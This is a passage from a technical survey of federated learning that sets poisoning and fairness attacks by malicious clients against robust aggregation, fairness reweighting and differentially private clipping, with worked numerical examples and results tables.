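Rance and Svoboda (2025) argue in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* that leaving out the defence to avoid these costs is also unsafe, because an attacker can target fairness directly. In their example, drug companies train a shared model of how molecules interact, and one company could make the model unfair by lowering its accuracy on competitors' drugs. A defence against this attack may itself make the model unfair by discarding data on rare interactions.

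In their attack, the attacker trains a model x that works well only on the data it favours. It then has to make the average of all clients' models equal x without seeing what the others send. It predicts the average of the others' models, w, by training honestly on its own data. With ten equally weighted clients, it sends 10x − 9w, so that −9w cancels the nine honest models. In the one-parameter example, an attacker that wants a result of −1 and correctly predicts 5/9 would send −10 − 5 = −15, the same number that reversed the model there. The attacker needs only a rough estimate of how much data the others hold.

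Rance and Svoboda tested this on three tasks, with one attacker in every round:

- **Census** used records of adults, held by ten clients. The attack lowered accuracy for women.
- **CIFAR-10** used small photographs, also held by ten clients. The attack favoured two of the ten classes.
- **Reddit** used comments held by 10,000 clients, of whom 100 took part per round. The attack lowered accuracy on whatever follows the word "I".

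The table gives overall accuracy. The number in brackets is how much the attack widened the accuracy gap between the data it favoured and the rest, compared with the same defence without an attack. Weak differential privacy is the combination of clipping and a little noise described in the previous section.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | Weak differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
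| Census | no | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 75.7% |
| Census | yes | 81.6% (+53.4) | 84.6% (−1.7) | 84.8% (+1.8) | 76.4% (+2.2) |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 17.9% (+85.2) | 63.8% (+6.3) | 63.1% (+6.3) | 17.6% (+85.3) |
| Reddit | no | 18.1% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| Reddit | yes | 4.5% (+118.9) | 18.0% (−0.2) | 17.9% (+0.2) | 4.5% (+108.4) |

The Reddit gaps are too large to be ordinary percentage-point differences, since the model is right at most 18% of the time. They therefore show little more than whether the attack worked.

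Krum and the trimmed mean kept the gap small on all three tasks, although the attack still lowered their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 28 points. Weak differential privacy failed on CIFAR-10 and Reddit with every setting that Rance and Svoboda tried. Its small number on Census is misleading because this defence had already widened the gap between common and uncommon data by 51.7 before any attack, so the attack could add little. The trimmed mean widened the same gap by about 2 and Krum by about 0.5.

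The attack also worked against three servers that used momentum-based methods to update the model. It was weaker when clients' data differed more, but still succeeded.

On these three tasks, leaving out the defence reduced fairness much more than Krum or the trimmed mean did. But the clients' data were random samples from one pool, so no honest client was very unusual. The attack was also easy to spot, because an attacker that sends 10x − 9w produces an outlier. *Fairis* (2026) describes fairness attacks that keep the model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, so that the malicious updates look normal in their size and the predictions they lead to. Distance-based rules such as Krum then have nothing to detect, and the paper proposes weighting clients by a fairness score instead.

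### Unfairness from the defence

Rance and Svoboda built two small tests in which an honest client is unusual. In the first, six clients train a simple network on the logical function OR, which returns 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. The input 01 makes up half of one client's data and never appears in anyone else's. No client is malicious, but the server defends against one attacker.

Without a defence, the network learned the whole function. With Krum or the trimmed mean, it never learned the answer for 01, so it scored 100% for the five similar clients and 50% for the sixth. Overall accuracy was still 92%, which hides most of the problem. Fairness reweighting could not fix this because the information never reached the model.

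They also argue that no detector that uses only the updates can solve this in general. If the correct answer for 01 were 0, a client that taught the network to answer 1 would be an attacker, yet it would send the same update as the honest client. The server needs information about the task to tell the two cases apart.

The server could know, for example, which groups the model should serve equally. Rance and Svoboda tried a defence that measures how each client's model affects the accuracy gap between predetermined groups and rejects any model that widens it. On CIFAR-10, the attack then widened the gap by only 0.34. But the defence failed in their second test, which used XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Again, only one client had examples of one of the four input combinations. That client's update made the model less fair for a round, although including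 it repeatedly would have made the finished model fairer. The defence rejected the update, and accuracy on the client's data was 75% instead of 100%.

Rance and Svoboda designed these extreme cases to fail, but *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) found the problem in more ordinary training. It tested six robust methods in training without a server, on three image datasets and with several attacks and network layouts. All six worsened group fairness to varying degrees compared with weighted averaging, even without attacks, and sophisticated attacks worsened it further. According to the study, this happens because the defences treat statistical deviation as a sign of an attack, which penalises minority clients. Malkani's heart data show that a robust rule can raise the accuracy of the worst-served client, but that is fairness across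 clients, and a model can improve on it while treating demographic groups less equally.

### Averaging in random buckets

One reply is to mix the updates before the robust rule sees them, so that unusual ones stand out less. Karimireddy and colleagues do this with buckets. In each round, the server:

1. puts the clients into random groups of size s, usually pairs;
2. averages the updates in each group;
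3. applies the robust rule to these averages.

Suppose the server pairs up the ten clients at random, with the attacker sending −10. In two thirds of the possible pairings, the unusual clients and the attacker are each paired with a common client. The five averages are then 1, 1, 0, 0 and −4.5, and their median is 0. In the remaining third, the median is 1. Over many rounds the result averages 0.33, compared with an honest average of 0.56 and a median of 1 without pairing. The unusual clients regain some influence, but the result now depends on the random pairing in each round.

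Karimireddy and colleagues tested pairs on MNIST's handwritten digits, with clients that held different digits. In one experiment, all 20 clients were honest, and each digit was rarer in the data than the one before. In the other, five of 25 clients carried out the mimic attack.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
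| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

With no attackers and no bucketing, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Grouping clients into buckets of two recovered most of the lost accuracy for the medians. Centred clipping hardly needed bucketing, which is consistent with Malkani's results six years later.

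However, one attacker spoils its whole bucket. Buckets of size s divide the variance among honest updates by s but can multiply the attackers' share by s. If 20% of clients are attackers, buckets of two can raise their share to 40%, and buckets of three can give them a majority. Small federations can have too few clients for bucketing. Malkani notes that it is impossible with four hospitals. With six, it leaves three buckets if there is one attacker and is impossible if there are two.

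### Averaging with the nearest neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a deterministic method, nearest-neighbour mixing. It replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule.

With ten clients and f = 1, each update is averaged with its eight nearest neighbours. For each of the nine honest clients, these are the other honest clients, because the attacker's −10 is the farthest away. Their mixed updates are therefore all 0.56, while the attacker's is −0.67. The median and Krum now both return 0.56, which is exactly the honest average.

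But the result depends on a good guess for f. If the server assumes three attackers, it averages each update with only six neighbours. A common client's six neighbours are the other common clients, so its mixed update stays at 1. The median is then 1 again, and the unusual clients have no effect on it. The mimic attack also still partly works. If the attacker sends +1 and f = 1, the median after mixing is 0.78.

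The guarantee improves by a factor of order f/n. If a rule has the coefficient κ on its own, then with mixing its coefficient is at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

Mixing lowers the coefficient for Krum with 100 clients and one attacker from about 6.1 to 0.57. With ten clients and one attacker, the bound is 6.9 with mixing and 6.75 without it, so the theory does not guarantee that mixing helps small federations.

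In experiments on MNIST, four of 17 clients were attackers, and the honest clients' data differed extremely from one another. The table shows each aggregation rule's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With buckets | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

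Buckets made the geometric median worse. Mixing helped every rule, but the best result was still 19 points below the 98% that training reached without attackers. These numbers are the highest accuracy at any point during training, and a server without test data could not identify that point.

Every method leaves an error of order (f/n) · G², so some of the loss is unavoidable in general. Karimireddy and colleagues found an exception when the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero near the best model, so honest clients agree more as training goes on, and attackers stand out. The proof requires the honest clients' disagreement to be small relative to their average gradient, and the limit gets stricter with more attackers. Clients whose data conflict, like the two that send −1 in the example, do not meet this condition.

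### Telling minorities from attackers

The remaining option is to give the server more information. In *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning* (2020), Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues warned that defences against poisoning could discriminate against minority groups, and proposed a way to tell legitimate differences from malicious ones. On a standard dataset, their method produced more accurate models than ordinary detection did.

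*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled dataset on the server, with 20 examples per class, to tell unusual honest clients from malicious ones. From these examples, the server computes the update that each class alone would produce. An honest client that holds 90% cats and 10% dogs should send roughly a mixture of the cat and dog updates in those proportions. An unusual class balance changes the proportions, but the update should still be close to a mixture. The server first rejects updates that are far too large, then those that fit no mixture well.

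The FUSE experiments used training that gives more weight to clients with high losses, with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round. On CIFAR-10, FUSE's accuracy under the worst of seven attacks was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the best rival. For the worst-served tenth of clients, the figures were 63.6% and 30.5%. Across four datasets, the server rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from honest clients with high losses. Without attacks, FUSE was one to three percentage points less accurate than the best rival on three of the four datasets.

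FUSE relies on clients differing only in how much of each class they hold. If a hospital's scans look different because it uses another scanner, its update may not match any mixture of classes, and the guarantees would not apply. The server also needs suitable data. Chen and colleagues point out that such data may resemble the clients' own records and so raise the privacy concerns that federated learning is supposed to avoid. An attacker whose update matches a plausible but misleading mixture of classes would also pass the mixture test.

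Both FUSE and nearest-neighbour mixing require the server to see every client's update, which secure aggregation would hide. Bucketing needs only the sum for each bucket, so clients could use secure aggregation within buckets. The server then could not check whether an unusual bucket contained an attacker or an honest minority.

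## What fairness reweighting gives to attackers

Robust aggregation reduces the influence of unusual honest clients, and fairness reweighting restores some of it. To reweight clients, the server needs to know which ones the model serves badly, and only the clients can measure this. A client that wants more influence can therefore claim that the model serves it badly.

### From a reported loss to a weight

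The fair objective of Li and colleagues adds up the terms pₖ/(q + 1) · Fₖ(w)^(q+1), where Fₖ is the loss of client k and pₖ its ordinary weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of F^(q+1)/(q + 1) is F^q · ∇F, so the gradient of the whole objective is

Σₖ pₖ · Fₖ(w)^q · ∇Fₖ(w).

Reweighting multiplies client k's gradient by Fₖ^q, which changes its size but not its direction. If the server normalizes the weights to sum to 1, client k's weight is pₖFₖ^q / Σⱼ pⱼFⱼ^q.

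In the example with ten clients, seven common clients have a loss of 0.5, two unusual ones have a loss of 2, and the tenth is the attacker. Setting q = 1 weights each client by its loss, so the common clients' weights add up to 3.5 and the unusual clients' to 4. The unusual clients' share of the honest weight rises from 2/9 (22%) to 4/7.5 (53%), and the average honest update moves from 0.56 to −0.07. But if the attacker reports a loss of 20, its share of the total weight rises from 10% to 20/27.5 (73%).

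| q | Unusual clients' share of the honest weight | Attacker's share if it reports a loss of 20 | Loss it must report to get half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 10% | impossible |
| 1 | 53% | 73% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 82% | 98% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.7% | almost 100% | 2.3 |

Clipping does not limit the influence a client gains from a larger weight if the server applies the weights afterwards. When updates are clipped to length 1, one client among ten can move the model by at most 0.1 per round with equal weights, but by up to 0.73 if it has 73% of the weight.

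The attacker's advantage also grows during training. An honest client's loss falls as the model learns from its data, so its extra weight disappears once the client no longer needs it. The attacker can keep reporting a loss of 20, and gets 92% of the weight once the nine honest losses have all fallen to 0.2.

A faulty client can gain influence in the same way without lying. Suppose a hospital's yes-or-no labels are so mixed up that they are random. No model can predict them, so the hospital's loss stays at about 0.69 or higher. If each of nine other hospitals reaches a loss of 0.1, the faulty one gets 44% of the weight with q = 1 and 84% with q = 2.

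The server could cap the losses it accepts. With a cap of 2, the attacker gets 21% of the weight, as much as each unusual client and about twice what the attacker would get under equal weights. But the server does not know the highest honest loss, and setting the cap below that loss takes weight from the clients that reweighting is supposed to help.

Worst-client (minimax) training is the limit for very large q, and under it an attacker in the example that reports any loss above 2 decides the whole update for that round. *H-nobs* notes that this approach also reportedly works well only with a handful of devices. Smaller values of q are less extreme, but in experiments covered in a later section, defences fail as q rises.

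### Screening updates by length

In many systems, each client multiplies its update by its loss to the power q and sends only the product. According to Sun and colleagues, who developed the FUSE filter, sending the loss separately would add a message that depends on private data and could weaken privacy. But when the server receives only the product, it cannot separate the two factors. With q = 1, a message of length 20 could come from a loss of 20 and an update of length 1, or from a loss of 2 and an update of length 10.

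Reweighting makes some updates longer, so an obvious defence is to limit their length. In H-nobs, Zhou and colleagues' method, the server sorts the weighted updates by length, drops the longest and averages the rest. The share it drops, β, must be at least the share of attackers, α.

In the ten-client example with q = 1, the common clients send 0.5 and the unusual ones send −2, so the honest messages average −0.06. If the attacker sends −20 and the server drops one message, it drops the attacker's and recovers this average. If the attacker sends +1.9, the server drops an unusual client's message instead, and the result is 0.38. If the server drops three messages to be safe, it removes both unusual clients' messages along with the attacker's, so the result is 0.5 and the fairness gain is lost.

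Zhou and colleagues proved that the server's result G differs from the true average gradient ∇H of the fair objective by at most

2α/(1 − β) · ‖∇H‖ + σ,

where σ is the largest distance between an honest client's weighted gradient and ∇H. They show with a small example that this bound cannot be tightened. Three honest gradients would be 4, 5 and 6, with an average of 5. The client that should send 5 is an attacker and sends −5.98. The server drops the 6 because it is the longest, and averages 4 and −5.98 to get −0.99. The error is 5.99, the bound is 6, and the model moves in the wrong direction.

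The bound helps prove that training gets close to a good model for the fair objective if fewer than a third of the clients are attackers. For strongly convex losses, the limit is stricter and depends on how much the curvature varies. If the steepest curvature is ten times the flattest, fewer than one in 21 clients must be attackers.

The guarantee has two gaps that matter for fairness. It does not limit how many high-loss clients the server drops, and it gets weaker as σ grows. Reweighting increases σ by enlarging the updates of unusual clients. In the example, σ is 1.6 for q = 0, 1.9 for q = 1 and 3.3 for q = 2.

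Zhou and colleagues measured how much screening reduces fairness on a spam-detection dataset. Eight of the 20 clients held only spam and 12 held only ordinary messages. The table shows the variance of accuracy across clients when nobody attacked. Lower variance is fairer.

| q | No screening | Longest 10% dropped | Longest 20% dropped | Longest 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 389 | 396 | 392 |
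| 1 | 269 | 327 | 331 | 349 |
| 2 | 156 | 253 | 243 | 260 |

With q = 1 or 2, dropping a fifth of the updates cancelled just over a quarter of the fairness gain. With q = 0, screening happened to remove some of the clients that disagreed most, which made the results more even.

When four of the 20 clients were attackers and q was 1, screening kept accuracy at 81.5% or higher under five attacks. The trimmed mean fell to 71.1% in its worst case, although it did better against attackers that trained on reversed labels. The median and Krum reached only about 62% even without an attack. The variance under attack rose and fell with no clear pattern, so these tests don't show how much robustness reduces fairness once attackers are present.

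Sun and colleagues also tested H-nobs in their FUSE experiments. Averaged over seven attacks, it rejected 22 to 36% of the updates from the 20% of honest clients with the highest losses, depending on the dataset. Under the worst attack for these clients, it rejected up to 92%. It caught 61 to 69% of the attackers' updates on average, but none under some attacks. When it catches none, the server drops four of the ten honest updates, and the attackers' share of the updates rises from 4 in 14 to 4 in 10. On CIFAR-10, H-nobs reached only 12% accuracy against attackers that reversed the sign of their updates, while reweighted training without any defence reached 76%.

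FUSE avoids part of this problem by estimating the loss from the update itself. Suppose the model's loss is 1 on cats and 3 on dogs, and a client holds equal numbers of both. Its average loss is 2, so with q = 1 it should send one whole cat update plus one whole dog update. The server can add these amounts to get the weight, 2, and use their proportions to work out the client's mixture and its expected loss. FUSE rejects updates whose total is far above the median, and uses the expected loss to set the size of the training step.

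When Sun and colleagues attacked FUSE with plausible mixtures of plausible size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.4% to 65.6%. Overestimating the number of attackers can also reduce the fairness weight that honest clients keep. In a test on handwritten digits, the server always assumed four attackers. When there were none, accuracy was stable, but honest clients kept only 61% of that weight in the worst case, compared with 84% when there were four.

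### Learning the weights during training

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server learn how much weight each client should have. The server looks for the model and the weights that together give the lowest weighted loss. No client may exceed a set maximum weight, and only a set number of clients may have any weight at all. One training step works like this:

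1. The server sends out the model, and the clients return their gradients.
2. The server builds a trial model with the current weights and sends it out. Each client i returns its loss Lᵢ and its gradient on the trial model.
3. The server raises or lowers each client's weight by β · (α · gᵢ·ḡ − Lᵢ), where gᵢ is the client's gradient from step 1, ḡ is the weighted average gradient on the trial model, and α and β are step sizes.
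4. It sets the lowest weights to zero, adjusts the others to respect the maximum, and updates the model.

A client's weight rises if its gradient agrees with the average and falls if its loss is high. Fairness reweighting instead raises the weight of high-loss clients, so an attacker that would report a loss of 20 there would report 0 here.

Suppose the attacker in the ten-client example sends +1, like the common clients, and reports a loss of 0. With α = 0.1 and a trial model that barely differs from the current one, the bracket in step 3 is −0.44 for the common clients, −2.06 for the unusual ones and 0.06 for the attacker. If the server excludes one client and weights the others equally, it excludes an unusual client. The result is 0.78, while the honest clients' average is 0.56.

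The method's robustness proof assumes that no attacker's gradient is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping. The error bound includes the term √(2f·ε/α), where ε is the average distance of the honest clients' losses from their mean. In the example, ε is 0.52 and this term alone is 3.2, almost six times the honest average. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model performs much worse for some clients than for others.

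Parsa and colleagues addressed a different problem. The clients that remain after a defence removes suspicious ones may hold too few examples of some classes, and weighting them equally does not correct that. In a test on handwritten digits with 40% attackers, the attackers' weights stayed low while the honest clients' weights settled at stable, useful values. Each training step takes two rounds of communication, though they found that faster learning can make up for this.

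### Clients that are only selfish

Some clients may want a better model for themselves without wanting to harm anyone. Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call them selfish clients in *FairRFL*. For example, a hospital with rare data might exaggerate its update so that the shared model fits its own patients.

In the ten-client example, suppose nobody is malicious, so eight clients send +1 and two send −1. Now one of the unusual clients wants the average to be −1. The other nine updates add up to 7, so it has to send −17. It cannot see those updates, but Augello and colleagues found that a client can estimate the others' average well from earlier rounds, because that average changes little between rounds.

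On CIFAR-10 and a human activity dataset, a selfish client raised accuracy on its own data by up to 39% and more than quadrupled the variance of accuracy across clients. Removing such a client would protect the others but also lose its rare data, which might help similar patients elsewhere.

The FairRFL server therefore tries to recover the update the client should have sent, using the median length of the clients' updates. In the example, the median length is 1, and keeping the sign of −17 but setting its length to 1 gives −1, the client's true update. In a model with many parameters, the exaggerated update also points in a different direction, so correcting its length alone is not enough. Augello and colleagues report that FairRFL restores uniform performance across the normal clients.

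FairRFL also adjusts q during training. Reweighting can help against a selfish client, because a model that moves towards that client's data gets worse for the other clients. Their losses and weights then rise, while the selfish client's fall. This works only if the selfish client does not also exaggerate its loss.

### Bias that leaves accuracy intact

Reweighting by loss also misses attacks on group fairness that preserve the model's overall accuracy, because these attacks barely change any client's loss. A bank's average loss can stay the same while the model wrongly rejects more women and fewer men.

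*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) describes one such attack. Malicious clients train normally, then change parts of the model that matter little for its main task to lower accuracy for one group. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where each participating client had a 10% chance of being malicious, the equal opportunity difference between men and women rose from 0.23 to 0.41, and accuracy fell from 91% to 88%.

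The gap rose from 0.19 to 0.36 with q-reweighting and from 0.16 to 0.31 with FairFed, a method designed for group fairness. It also stayed above 0.3 in most tests with Krum. Distance-based filters miss the attack because malicious clients keep their updates close to the honest ones they would otherwise have sent.

*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack in which one client in ten trains for accuracy and unfairness at the same time. Unfairness is measured mainly by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The table shows the results on Adult, a census dataset on income, with FairFed and another fairness method, FairTrade, for comparison. All values are in percent or percentage points.

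| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Gap, no attack | Gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.8 | 72.4 | 37.1 | 44.3 |
| Krum | 67.0 | 72.6 | 26.7 | 38.3 |
| Median | 72.4 | 72.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.7 | 71.9 | 37.5 | 41.4 |
| FairFed | 70.8 | 72.3 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| FairTrade | 70.8 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Accuracy did not drop by more than a point under any rule, so a server that monitors only accuracy would not detect the attack. The median and trimmed mean limited the damage but did not prevent it. Krum's result is hard to interpret because Kasyap and colleagues say that it does not select the malicious model, yet the gap widened the most under Krum, and its accuracy without an attack was unusually low.

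The attack's headline figure of a 90% increase in bias makes it sound more dramatic than it was. The figure comes from another dataset, where the gap under FairTrade, which trains clients to balance fairness and accuracy, rose from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Kasyap and colleagues divided the increase by the higher number. FairTrade kept the gap far smaller than the other rules did, and plain averaging had a gap of 15 points on the same data before any attack.

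When Kasyap and colleagues divided the Adult data among clients by attribute instead of at random, the attack did much more damage, with two malicious clients raising the gap to more than 94 points under every rule except FairTrade. The attack was also easier to notice, because accuracy fell to about 50%.

### How to game a relative score

FairFed tries to limit biased clients by comparing their fairness with everyone's. Each client measures its local unfairness Fₖ, for example the equal opportunity difference on its own data, and reports it. The server averages these scores, weighted by the number of records, to get a global score. It then computes each client's distance from the global score, Δₖ = |F_global − Fₖ|, and changes the client's weight by

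−β · (Δₖ − Δ̄),

where Δ̄ is the average distance and β sets how strongly fairness counts. Clients that are close to the global score gain weight and the others lose it.

The weakness is that a client can be close to the global score without being fair. Suppose three equally large banks each start with a third of the weight. Two are honest and have scores of 0.1 and 0.5, and the third is an attacker that gives its model a score of 0.3. The global score is 0.3, so the distances from it are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. With β = 1, the attacker's weight rises to 47% after one round, and each honest bank's falls to 27%. If the scores stayed the same, the attacker would have all the weight after five rounds. The bank with a score of 0.1 has the fairest model, but it loses as much weight as the bank with the least fair one.

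*Fairis* proves that an attacker can raise its weight by matching the global score, but also shows why this attack is limited. The global score includes the attacker's own score, so if the attacker keeps adjusting its model to match, its score approaches the honest clients' average. If the honest clients are fair, the attacker's model has to become fair too.

In a test on German credit records, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%. Its model's equal opportunity difference was 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it tried to be as unfair as possible. On two other datasets, the attacker never matched the global score within 16 rounds. The flaw in FairFed is therefore real, but an attacker gains little from it when honest clients are fair. In the tests by Kasyap and colleagues, FairFed instead failed because the clients had similar data, and so similar scores, which led it to give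 them almost the same weights as plain averaging.

### Weighting by absolute unfairness

Fairis replaces the relative score with an absolute one. Client k's weight is proportional to

η − Fₖ,

where Fₖ is its own equal opportunity difference, between 0 and 1, and η is a number slightly above 1. If three clients have scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.85, and η is 1.01, the unnormalised weights are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.16. The biased client gets 9% of the total. With η = 1.32 it gets 17%, so a larger η treats clients more equally.

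The paper proves three properties:

- **Monotone weight reduction:** if a client's unfairness rises and the others' stays the same, its weight falls. The weight has the form a/(a + S), where a = η − Fₖ and S is the total for the other clients, and this fraction shrinks as a shrinks.
- **Demographic participation:** every client has a positive weight, because η is larger than any possible score. FairFed, by contrast, cut one client's weight to zero in a test on Taiwanese credit data.
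- **Non-gamesmanship:** a biased client cannot get the weight it would have if it were perfectly fair. Matching the global score does not help, because the formula does not use it.

The weight reduction also applies to the combined weight of a minority of colluding clients. An attacker could still make up for a small weight by sending a larger update, so Fairis clips every update to length C. This limits the attacker's effect on the model to the attacker's weight times C.

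The tests used three clients, one of them an attacker that trained to widen the gap between groups such as men and women. The next table compares the attacker's weight at η = 1.01 with the one-third weight it would have if all clients were weighted equally. The second column shows how much the attacker's accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with training without an attack. A small change makes the attack hard to notice.

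| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Attacker's weight | Compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit, weakest attack | 1.2 | 26.8% | −20% |
| Taiwan credit, stronger | 0.5 | 19.8% | −41% |
| Taiwan credit, stronger still | 3.8 | 15.2% | −54% |
| German credit, weakest attack | 4.0 | 32.4% | −3% |
| Adult, weakest attack | 5.7 | 34.3% | +3% |
| Adult, strongest attack | 20.1 | 18.3% | −45% |

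The paper's main result, a 41 to 54% cut in the weight of a hard-to-notice attacker, comes only from the Taiwan data. On Adult, the weakest attacker got slightly more than an equal share of the weight because the honest clients were already so unfair that it looked fair by comparison. A client gets more than an equal share whenever its unfairness score is below the average, however high that average is. Fairis therefore needs a fair majority to limit an attacker's weight. A relative rule like FairFed adapts to an unfair majority, but attackers can game it.

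Giving the attacker less weight did not always make the model fairer for honest clients. On the German data, honest clients' average equal opportunity difference under a strong attack was 0.364 with Fairis, compared with 0.390 for plain averaging. On the Taiwan data it stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method, and on Adult Fairis gave no advantage. The tests used only three random seeds and omitted FairTrade, which the paper calls the most important missing comparison.

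### Scores that nobody can check

All three proofs assume that clients report their scores honestly, which the paper calls its sharpest limitation. If the client with a score of 0.85 in the example reports 0 instead, its weight rises from 9% to 38%, the largest of the three clients' weights. The assumption is strong because it requires an attacker that corrupts its model to still report its score truthfully.

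Authenticating the messages would not prevent false scores, because it only verifies who sent them. Clients would have to prove that they computed their scores correctly, for example with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is right without revealing the data behind it. A client could still choose misleading data for the calculation. Because the scores arrive unencrypted, the server also learns which clients are more biased than others.

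Fairness scores can also mislead when clients report them honestly. Suppose one hospital has 99 men and one woman with a disease, and the model detects all of them. Another has one man and 99 women with the disease, and the model detects none. Each hospital reports a difference of 0 between the detection rates for men and women. Across both hospitals, the model detects 99% of the men and 1% of the women. No rule that relies only on each client's own score can identify this disparity.

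## What clipping and noise do to badly served clients

Fairness reweighting can fail even when every client is honest, because clipping and noise, the two steps that make training private, disadvantage the clients that reweighting is meant to help. Clients that the model serves badly tend to send the largest updates, and clipping shrinks those most. The amount of noise does not depend on a group's size, so it hides a small group's contribution much more than a large group's.

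### Two routes to unequal harm

Suppose a model already suits 90 of 100 clients. These 90 send updates of +0.2, and the other ten, whose data the model fits badly, send −4. The sum is −22, so the model moves towards the ten. If the server clips updates to length 1, the 90 short updates stay as they are and the ten long ones become −1. The sum is now +8, so the model moves away from the ten.

Noise harms small groups of clients even when clipping leaves their updates unchanged. With C = 1 and ε = 0.5 per round, a trusted server adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 to every parameter of the summed updates. If only 20 clients need a parameter to change, for example because it responds to a rare symptom, their updates to that parameter add up to at most 20, about twice the noise's standard deviation. If 980 clients need a parameter to change, their updates can add up to 980, about 100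 times the standard deviation. The noise partly cancels over many rounds, but the large group's maximum total remains 49 times the small group's.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that private training lowers accuracy most for under-represented groups. Later researchers have reused one of their tests, which trains a digit classifier after removing about nine tenths of the eights. Theoretical work has come more slowly. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), Xu and Chen analysed how small neural networks learn features under clipping and noise to explain this unequal harm.

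The privacy guarantee does not require a model to neglect small groups. With ε = 1 per image, group privacy allows the removal of a whole class of 600 images to change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to e^600, which is effectively no limit. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, point out that such bounds are too weak to explain the accuracy gaps. The gaps come from the way training achieves privacy, so a better method can narrow them at the same ε.

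### Clipping bounds that shrink to suit the majority

The clipping bound C is hard to choose. A low bound distorts the updates, and a high one requires more noise. Adaptive clipping lets the data decide by changing C after every step:

C ← C · exp(η · (b − γ))

Here b is the share of gradients longer than τ · C (with noise added for privacy), γ is the share the designer wants, and η sets how fast the bound changes. The bound shrinks when b is below γ.

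Zhao and colleagues show how this goes wrong when estimating the average of points of which 60% lie at 0 and 40% at 1, so the right answer is 0.4. Each point's gradient is its distance from the current estimate, τ is 1 and γ is 50%. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 and the bound is 0.5. The points at 0 have gradients of length 0.1 and the points at 1 have gradients of length 0.9, so only 40% exceed the bound and it shrinks. It keeps shrinking until it falls below 0.1 and clips the majority too. All gradients then have the same length, so the estimate moves toward the larger group, at 0. As it does, the majority's gradients get shorter and the bound shrinks with them. The estimate ends at 0.

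Their remedy is to set a minimum for C. In this example, a minimum of 0.1 would leave the estimate at 0.07, a minimum of 0.5 would bring it to 0.33, and any minimum of 0.6 or more would give the correct 0.4. The designer therefore still has to choose the minimum, although Zhao and colleagues report that a fixed minimum of 0.1 came close to the best result in all their settings.

Adaptive clipping with a minimum bound was tested on five datasets with differential privacy for single records. On handwritten digits with few eights and on Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping without a minimum, by 7 points over a method that scales all gradients to about the same length, and by 5 points over a constant bound tuned for the task. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of pictures in every class, and its hardest classes are pullovers,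 coats and shirts, which look alike. Clipping can therefore hurt a group that is hard to classify even if the group isn't small.

The method uses little of the privacy budget. The noise on the count b is ten times as large as the noise on the gradients, so the count uses only as much budget as lowering the gradient noise by 0.5% would. But the experiments used data held in one place. In a federation with user-level privacy, the server would have to count clients' updates. With a gradient noise multiplier of 1, the count would carry noise of 10, which is 1% of a round with 1,000 phones but more than the number of hospitals in most medical federations. The method's advantage was also less consistent at very low ε.

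### Clipping after reweighting

Clipping shortens the updates that reweighting has made larger. In the ten-client example with q = 1 and no attacker, the seven common clients send 0.5 and the two unusual ones send −2. The table shows these updates after clipping at three different bounds. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the noise relative to its value at a bound of 0.5.

| Clipping bound | Messages after clipping | Unusual clients' share of the weight | Average | Noise |
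|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 22% | 0.28 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 and −1 | 36% | 0.17 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 and −2 | 53% | −0.06 | 4 |

With a bound of 0.5, all messages have the same length, and the average is exactly half of the unweighted 0.56. The server could have got the same direction without collecting the clients' losses. A bound of 2 preserves the reweighting but needs four times the noise. The total weight also rises, from 4.5 to 7.5, so after dividing by it, the noise is 2.4 times as large.

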